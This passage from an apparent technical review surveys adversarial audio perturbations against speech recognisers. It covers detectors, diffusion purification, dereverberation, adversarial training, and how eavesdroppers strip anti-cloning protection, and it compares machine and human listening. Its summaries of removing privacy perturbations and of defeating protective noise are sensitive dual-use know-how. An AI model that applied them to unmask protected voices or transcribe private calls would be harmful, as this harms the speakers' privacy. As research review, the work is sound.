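False alarms are the main drawback for users. Hussain and colleagues could detect most targeted attacks by people who didn't know about the detector, without flagging any of their 100 unaltered recordings. With so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which would block a legitimate command every day or two for someone who gives 20 a day.

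This kind of comparison did little better than guessing against AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues suspect that the distortions leave the attack's reverberation-like filter mostly intact. They also had to compare the model's probabilities instead of transcripts, which may have made detection harder.

### Cleaning the recording with a trained model

Diffusion purification hides the perturbation in noise and then removes the noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the first step, as used in a cleaner called AudioPure, as

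noisy version = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε,

where ε is random noise and a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.99, the speech keeps 99.5% of its amplitude and the noise has a typical amplitude of 0.1, where 1 is full scale, far above the cap on MUTE's perturbations. A network trained on speech then removes the noise step by step, and ideally the perturbation disappears with it. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation, while too much destroys details of the voice that the network has to invent.

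Cleaning audio to recover its words may also erase the faint traces that reveal a synthetic voice, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). A bank that cleans calls before transcribing them should therefore run its deepfake detector on the original audio as well.

How much a cleaner can remove depends on what its designer knows about the perturbation. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025; not the AudioHijack team) tested this with perturbations that hide a speaker's identity. An iterative search made some of them separately for each recording, and a trained network made the others in a single pass.

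The table gives the equal error rate of a speaker-verification program for male voices. A high rate means the speaker's identity is well hidden, and a rate above 50% means the program does worse than guessing.

| Recording | Made by iterative search | Made by a network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Protected | 56.7% | 18.6% |
| After an ordinary noise remover | 56.6% | 18.1% |
| After adding faint random noise | 13.0% | 4.9% |
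| After a remover trained on protected examples | 30.7% | 1.3% |
| After a remover trained together with the network | – | 1.2% |

An ordinary noise remover was almost useless, probably because it had learned to recognise noises such as traffic and machinery. Adding noise worked much better, although it lowered the PESQ score from 3.64 to 3.16 for the iterative perturbations. Against these perturbations, adding noise also beat the remover trained on examples, but the two did about equally well with a different verification program.

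The trained remover almost completely exposed the speakers protected by the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network's perturbations are easier to learn because the network makes them in one pass. This is a problem for live protection, which often relies on a network or a universal perturbation.

The last row describes a remover that the researchers trained together with the generator, not an eavesdropper with full knowledge. The generator learned to make perturbations that this remover could undo. The restored audio was nearly identical to the original recording and had the same word error rate, 4.08%. Someone could use such a pair to publish a protected recording and give the remover only to trusted people, who could then restore the original.

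### Perturbations that people can hear but accept

A filter that deletes inaudible sound can't remove an audible echo. The echo and the voice add together before they reach the filter, so it can't test the echo separately. For example, an echo at half amplitude can change a 70 dB harmonic to 64 dB or 73.5 dB, depending on the harmonic's frequency. The harmonic is usually still well above the masking threshold, so Dompteur's filter keeps it at the wrong level. A stricter setting would delete more of the speech without correcting the remaining harmonics.

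The filter might remove part of AdvReverb's perturbation, which mainly changes the weak, late echoes. The next sounds in the sentence often mask these echoes, but they are audible in pauses, where the filter would keep them. The filter would do even less against dips in volume, because it can only remove sound. The researchers tested *Dompteur* only with additive perturbations, so these predictions are based on how the filter works, not an experiment.

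More promising countermeasures reverse the change. Reversing an echo is called dereverberation. Take the simple room described earlier, whose response to a click is 1, 0, 0.5 and which turns the samples 2, 4, 1 into 2, 4, 2, 2, 0.5. A program given this response can work from left to right, subtracting half of each recovered sample from the sample two places later. It gets 2, 4, 1, 0, 0, which is the original samples followed by two zeros. If the program is wrongly set for an echo that arrives one sample later instead of two, it gets 2, 3, 0.5, 1.75, −0.375, which is a new distortion of the original.

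In practice, the program has to estimate the response from the recording. It can't restore a frequency that the filter has removed completely, and boosting one that the filter has nearly removed also boosts the noise at that frequency.

Wang and colleagues tested dereverberation against ClearMask, which protects against voice cloning partly by adding a short artificial room response. They assumed the cloner knows about this response and tries to cancel it, but doesn't know its length. The cloner failed at every length tried. WaveGuard's simple changes and mel inversion also failed, as the researchers had expected, because there was no added noise to remove.

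This is good evidence that ClearMask as a whole is hard to reverse, but weak evidence that reverberation alone is. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to ClearMask's other two stages, which remove frequencies and change the texture of the sound, because dereverberation can't reverse them. They also tested mathematical cancellation but not a network trained to remove echoes. LiveMask, the live version, may be easier to undo because it gives each user a single filter, which leaves the same pattern in everything that user says.

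Dereverberation could also harm ordinary recordings by removing helpful early reflections, or by treating the end of a vowel as an echo and cutting it short. Heavier processing carries more risk. In the removability study, a cleaner that regenerated the whole waveform raised the word error rate from 4.82% to 8.75% on speech protected by the iterative search.

Slow changes in level or tone, such as those caused by a talker turning away, are easier to correct. A recogniser can subtract the recent average from each frequency band, which cancels any change that lasts longer than the averaging period. But a correction that takes a second is too slow to repair a dip lasting 20 milliseconds. Gain control fast enough to repair the dip would also amplify any background noise in the natural silence before a "t". If the voice is 30 dB above the noise and the gain control raises a quiet moment by 20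 dB, the noise in that moment will be only 10 dB below the voice.

If a dip removes the sound completely, the program has nothing to amplify and must fill the gap. Filling it with faint noise can help, as it did in the tests of ACE, and a system that rebuilds missing words from context can help more. But such a system can also write a fluent sentence that nobody said, which is worse than an obvious gap if the missing word was the dose of a medicine.

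### Training the recogniser on altered speech

Engineers can also make the recogniser less sensitive to the perturbation instead of altering the recording. Yakura and Sakuma describe a 2015 method that trains recognisers on speech filtered with room responses from many places, so that they recognise a word whether it is spoken in a bathroom or an office. This needs no extra processing when someone speaks, and it should help with any echo that resembles the training examples. Such training may partly explain why EchoGuard did so poorly against Whisper.

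However, testing a recogniser in random rooms is a weaker test than using rooms chosen to cause errors. Suppose it mishears a sentence in 1% of simulated rooms. A person speaking in a random room will seldom have trouble, but an attacker who can try 300 random rooms has a 95% chance of finding one that causes an error, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. An attacker who can follow the gradient of the loss needs far fewer attempts.

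Adversarial training prepares for this by searching for a harmful change during training:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest ℓ(f(x′), y) over all allowed versions x′ of x].

Here y is the correct transcript. The program finds a version of the audio that the recogniser gets wrong, then adjusts the recogniser's weights so that it gets that version right, and repeats this throughout training. Each adjustment needs a new search. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to a voice-cloning system, with 1,000 search steps per example, training took over 20 days, 150 times as long as usual. They also say the method makes the system worse at producing ordinary speech, and they don't report whether the method defeated ClearMask.

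The choice of allowed versions also matters, because a recogniser trained against faint noise has not specifically learned to handle strong echoes. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* makes a similar argument about voices, and tests adversarially trained recognisers with voice-conversion software, which keeps the words and produces natural-sounding speech. Engineers could add echoes, movements and dips to the allowed versions, but they would still have to decide how strong an echo can be before it is no longer fair to expect the correct transcript.

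### Cleaning speech that someone wanted to protect

An eavesdropper can remove perturbations with the same methods a company uses to defend its voice assistant. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well protection against voice cloning survives these methods. They used six cloning systems and three tools that add protective noise, including AntiFake. They included only cases in which a clone made from the unprotected speech had passed at least one speaker-verification program.

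When the protected speech was not cleaned, the two programs accepted fewer than 20% of the clones on average. After cleaning with AudioPure, one program accepted 60%. Fan and colleagues then built a stronger cleaner that repairs some of the damage caused by diffusion, and the two programs accepted 71% and 82% of the clones. Twenty listeners also found that cleaning made the clones sound more like the real speaker.

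AntiFake held up best, but even its protection failed for 66% or 76% of clones after the stronger cleaning, depending on the program. Its recordings also sounded worst in the tests of Silence-the-Mimic and ClearMask. This fits the pattern that louder perturbations are harder to remove, and it makes protection that is both faint and lasting seem unlikely.

The researchers also let the protector adapt with full knowledge of the stronger cleaner. One program still accepted more than 80% of the clones, though this test covered only one protection tool and one cloning system. The protector's search also had to approximate the slope through the cleaner. A better search might therefore protect more voices, just as a better attack might defeat *Dompteur*.

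Detecting a perturbation is less useful to an eavesdropper than removing it. A voice assistant can defeat the attack by refusing any command in which it detects a perturbation, but an eavesdropper still needs to know what was said. The changes made to audio for detection sometimes recover the words as well. In one of WaveGuard's published examples, a universal perturbation made DeepSpeech transcribe a short question as nonsense, but DeepSpeech transcribed it correctly after the samples were stored with fewer bits.

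Timing also favours the eavesdropper, because someone who publishes a protected recording can't update the copies others have saved. An assistant's owner, by contrast, can update its defences after learning of a new attack.

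## Why recognisers fail where listeners do not

Echoes, simulated movements and dips in volume protect a caller only while recognisers cope with them worse than people do. The reasoning behind these methods has four premises:

1. Listeners tolerate certain distortions.
2. Recognisers tolerate them less well.
3. A program can exploit the difference without the listener objecting.
4. The difference will last.

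The research on hearing supports the claim about listeners, though older people and people with hearing loss tolerate less distortion. The distortion must be strong enough to mislead the recogniser but weak enough for listeners to accept. AudioShield's mediocre ratings for sound quality suggest that the range of usable settings can be narrow. The two claims about recognisers are less certain, and the evidence on them has changed a good deal since 2022.

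### Classic hearing experiments repeated on networks

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested several recognisers on speech damaged in ways that hearing researchers have used since the 1950s. They varied the strength of each manipulation and checked by eye whether the recognisers' error curves had the same shape as the published curves for people.

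| Manipulation | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Playing short stretches backwards | Follow stretches of up to about 50 ms almost perfectly | Much the same |
| Shuffling the samples within short stretches | Get worse quickly as the stretches get longer | Much the same, failing at about 2 ms |
| Speeding speech up or slowing it down | Cope up to a factor of three or four | Much the same |
| Replacing part of the speech with noise or silence | Do well at some rates of interruption and badly at others | Differ from people and from each other |
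| Speeding speech up, then inserting silences | Recover much of what the speeding up had cost them | Get steadily worse |

The last manipulation is called repackaging. A program might squeeze 250 milliseconds of speech into 83 and follow it with 167 milliseconds of silence, which restores the original pace. People understand this much better than the same fast speech without silences. Adding the silences did not improve any of the recognisers at any setting.

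These results suggest which distortions are worth using. VoiceSecure plays very short stretches of speech backwards, but the recognisers coped with reversed stretches of about the same length as people did, so that step probably adds little protection. Gaps look more promising. Repackaging, which alternates triple-speed speech with silence, gives the clearest difference between people and recognisers. Listeners would understand it on a call, but they would object to how bizarre it sounds.

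Adolfi and colleagues doubted that more training or larger networks would remove the differences between recognisers and listeners. One explanation they discuss is that brain rhythms help people divide speech into syllable-sized pieces, and the networks have no equivalent. But the recognisers they tested predate Whisper, and the one that came closest to people on speech with gaps was a newer design, first trained on speech without transcripts. Newer recognisers may already have been moving towards human performance.

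### Sounds that only a network recognises

A model metamer is a sound that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural recording, although the two sounds may be very different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for two networks trained to recognise words. They started with white noise and adjusted it until the activity it produced at a chosen stage of the network matched that for a clip of speech. The network then classified both sounds as the same word. Twenty people listened to the metamers and picked the word they heard from a list of 793.

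People could usually recognise the word when the metamer matched an early stage of the network, but mostly couldn't when it matched a late stage, even though the network still could. Changes to the networks' design and training made the metamers easier to recognise but never as easy as natural speech.

Feather and colleagues' metamers show that networks recognise sounds people do not, whereas protecting a caller requires a network to fail on sounds people do recognise. They also found that how recognisable a network's metamers were to people was a poor predictor of how easily adversarial perturbations fooled the network. A recogniser could therefore become much harder to attack and still process speech differently from a person.

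The mismatches also seem to be partly specific to each network. Metamers that people failed to recognise tended to be unrecognisable to other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several vision networks at once became recognisable to people. If speech recognisers behave similarly, a perturbation that exploits one network's mismatches will often fail on another, and an eavesdropper could overcome the perturbation by running two or three recognisers and comparing the transcripts.

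### Recognisers that beat listeners in noise

By late 2022, Radford and colleagues had compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The transcribers were better by only a fraction of a percentage point. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) played sentences in noise to native speakers of British English. According to UZH's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they did about equally well.

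De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe recordings in which the speech ranged from 2.5 dB quieter to 10 dB louder than the noise. They also tested the recordings after passing them through software that removes noise by generating cleaner speech. The table gives their accuracy scores as word error rates.

| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | After noise removal |
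|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 31.0% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 26.6% |

The two older recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, clearly tolerate noise less well than people do, but Whisper and Parakeet tolerate it at least as well. If someone adds this much noise to a call, the listener will stop understanding it before an eavesdropper using Whisper or Parakeet does. The listeners could replay the clips, so the result doesn't come from hearing each one only once.

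The last column is more encouraging for people who want to protect their speech. The noise remover left unfamiliar distortions in the speech, which roughly doubled people's errors but multiplied Parakeet's by five. De Oliveira and colleagues think the strong recognisers' training data included plenty of noise but few distortions of this kind. Parakeet still made fewer errors than people, but its lead had halved.

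People also keep an advantage when context can't help. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a test of people and recognisers on spoken New Jersey licence plate numbers damaged by speech compression and bursts of transmission errors. People generally did better than Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper. Context can't help with a card number read over the phone either, and that number is often what the caller most wants to protect.

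Listeners' hearing also varies widely. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026), blind, sighted and hearing-impaired listeners repeated Arabic sentences heard over the noise of passengers boarding a plane. With the noise 10 dB above the speech, blind listeners got 85% of words right, sighted listeners 60%, Whisper 55% and hearing-impaired listeners without their hearing aids 25%. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper also gives Whisper error rates of 25% for commands and 20% for questions at this noise level, which can't average to the 45% implied by its overall score. But hearing-impaired listeners did worst whichever figures are used. A distortion that makes Whisper fail but leaves speech intelligible to the average listener could still make a call useless to hearing-impaired listeners.

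### Echoes and gaps in 2026

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured current recognisers on distortions closer to those that protect a caller.

In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances and tested 11 versions of recognisers from the Qwen3-ASR, Whisper, Parakeet, Nemotron and Cohere families. They simulated rooms with reverberation times (RT60) between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds.

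*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people with memory loss. It reports tests of audiobook recordings on a commercial recogniser, which it calls only a "hosted speech API". The simulated room had a reverberation time (RT60) of 0.35 seconds, typical of a small furnished room.

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) averaged results from seven widely used recognisers, some proprietary and some open. Besides reverberation, they tried noise gaps, inserting three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between fragments of speech. The bursts don't cover or remove any words.

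| Speech tested | Clean | Reverberation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (Haq and colleagues) | 6.0% | 9.8% | 11.8%, at various levels |
| Audiobooks (Jawaid and colleagues) | 5.70% | 10.03% | 9.29%, at an SNR of 10 dB |
| English read aloud (Tay and colleagues) | 4.1% | 9.5% | 6.7%, in gaps |
| English conversation (Tay and colleagues) | 19.9% | 31.9% | 87.6%, in gaps |

Ordinary reverberation still causes recognisers trouble. A room with an RT60 of 0.35 seconds would seldom make a listener with normal hearing miss a word, but it nearly doubled the error rate in the test by Jawaid and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because they transcribed only part of each set, in consecutive blocks rather than a random sample. Almost all the errors were wrong words, which are harder for an eavesdropper to spot than missing ones.

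An echo that makes a recogniser get four more words in a hundred wrong doesn't keep a conversation private. The same recogniser had an error rate of 12.33% on a harder set of speakers with no added echo, so the change of speakers raised its error rate more than the echo did.

The 87.6% figure for noise gaps probably overstates the protection they give. The gaps barely affected English read aloud, and raised the character error rate for Chinese conversation only from 14.6% to 24.9%. For Japanese and Korean conversation the rate reached about 140%, which is possible only if the recognisers added a lot of text that nobody had said. The words people did say may still be in the transcript among the invented ones.

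A few transcripts with very high error rates can also distort an average. De Oliveira and colleagues found one recording on which Whisper repeated itself until its error rate passed 2,000%. If six of the seven recognisers had stayed at 20% on English conversation and the seventh had reached 493%, the average would be the same 87.6%, but an eavesdropper could use one of the other six.

Noise gaps would be awkward on a live call too. Five gaps of 0.4 seconds add two seconds to a sentence, so the program would fall further behind the speaker with each sentence unless it used natural pauses. The person at the other end would also hear every burst.

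### Average distortion and chosen distortion

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested the same recognisers on natural distortions, which nobody designed to cause errors, and on adversarial perturbations. The natural distortions included noise, echoes, accents and sound effects. The adversarial perturbations were additive, with SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, and were made with full access to the recogniser. Lower numbers in the table mean a more robust recogniser.

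| Recogniser | Natural distortion | Perturbation made for each recording | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The two adversarial columns give the rise in word error rate in percentage points. The natural column adjusts that rise for how badly each distortion damaged the sound, so only the rankings can be compared across all three columns. Whisper and Parakeet handled natural distortion far better than wav2vec 2.0 but did much worse against perturbations made for each recording. Robustness to natural distortion evidently doesn't protect a recogniser from adversarial perturbations.

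This supports the claim that a difference between people and machines will last, but mainly for people who have access to both the recording and the recogniser when they search for a perturbation. A caller usually has neither. The universal perturbation, which suits live speech better, raised Whisper's error rate by only 6.2 points, even though its designers had access to the model's parameters. Larger increases are possible, since AudioShield did much better against a later version of Whisper without access to its parameters, though it reduced sound quality.

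### What more training can and can't fix

Patman and Chodroff tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours, or 40 days, of English. According to UZH, the Whisper model that outperformed their listeners was trained on more than 500 years of speech. The variety of training data probably matters at least as much as the quantity. Shah and colleagues found that Whisper was especially robust to echoes and sound effects, and suggest that its training data included films, music and recordings from many kinds of room. Across all the recognisers in their benchmark, the hours of training data had only a minor effect on robustness, while larger models tended to be more robust.

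Haq and colleagues conclude that the remaining weakness comes from training data rather than the recogniser's design, but their evidence is mixed. Extra training on British speakers with telephone-like sound cut one Nemotron model's average error rate from 18.2% to 16.1%, but similar training cut Parakeet's only from 16.6% to 16.5%.

A company that knows which distortion to expect can adapt a model with little computation. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio-language models on multiple-choice questions about recordings. When a synthetic voice in the recording spoke a wrong answer, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-Omni, fell from 73.0% to 40.0%. The researchers then trained eight small vectors to place between the audio and the question, leaving the model unchanged. Accuracy with the misleading voice rose to 73.6%. Training took less than nine hours on a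 single graphics processor.

The improvement barely extended to reverberation, which the researchers had left out of the training. A one-second RT60 reduced the original models' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points and the adapted models' by 3 to 9. No one designed a new attack against the adapted models either. So it seems easy to train a model to handle a known distortion, but much harder to prepare it for every distortion in advance. A new distortion may protect its inventor well until it becomes common enough for companies to train on.

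### If recognisers tolerated everything that people do

The strongest objection to this approach is that it depends on a fault engineers are working to remove. If a recogniser correctly transcribed all speech that an ordinary listener can follow, no echo, movement or dip could protect a call, however cleverly a program chose it. Any distortion strong enough to cause errors would also stop the other person from understanding.

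No recogniser is close to matching human listeners on every input, which is a much higher standard than good average performance. But companies have good reason to keep improving how recognisers handle echoes and dropouts, because their customers call from kitchens and cars. Recognisers can also improve beyond human performance, and they already exceed it in steady noise.

Perturbations hidden below the masking threshold might still cause errors in a recogniser that tolerates every distortion people tolerate naturally, because it can also respond to sounds that people can't hear. Ordinary recordings seldom contain inaudible sound designed to cause errors, so ordinary training does little to make a recogniser less sensitive to it. Engineers would have to remove that sound deliberately, as *Dompteur* does, or train the recogniser to resist it.

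Masking is hard to use on a live call, so the objection applies more strongly to live protection than to attacks on audio files or to protecting a recording before publishing it.

One reply is that protection doesn't have to be perfect if it makes eavesdropping expensive. If software transcribes an hour of speech for 10 cents and a person charges $60, an archive of 100,000 hours costs $10,000 to transcribe by machine and $6 million by hand. An eavesdropper who has to pay people will have only a few chosen calls transcribed.

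This works only if the eavesdropper has to pay the extra cost on every call. If they can spend $5,000 once to adapt a recogniser to a popular protection program, that comes to 5 cents an hour over the same archive. Programs that apply the same filter or universal perturbation for every user are the most vulnerable. Varying the distortion between users and calls would help.

An eavesdropper may also learn enough from a bad transcript, depending on which words are lost. In one test by Haq and colleagues, with other people talking in the background, a version of Qwen3-ASR had a word error rate of 49.8%, close to the 52% that VoiceSecure achieved. A language model given those transcripts still identified exactly what the customer wanted 67% of the time. Most of the errors were in filler words, and the important words survived. Elsewhere in the same study, important words were lost, and the recognisers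 got the name of a common shop right only 56.3% of the time.

The reply is strongest for information that soon loses its value. A security code that expires in ten minutes is safe if the scammer's software fails to recognise it during the call. But a medical diagnosis may stay sensitive for decades, and someone who has recorded it can keep the recording until a better recogniser is available.
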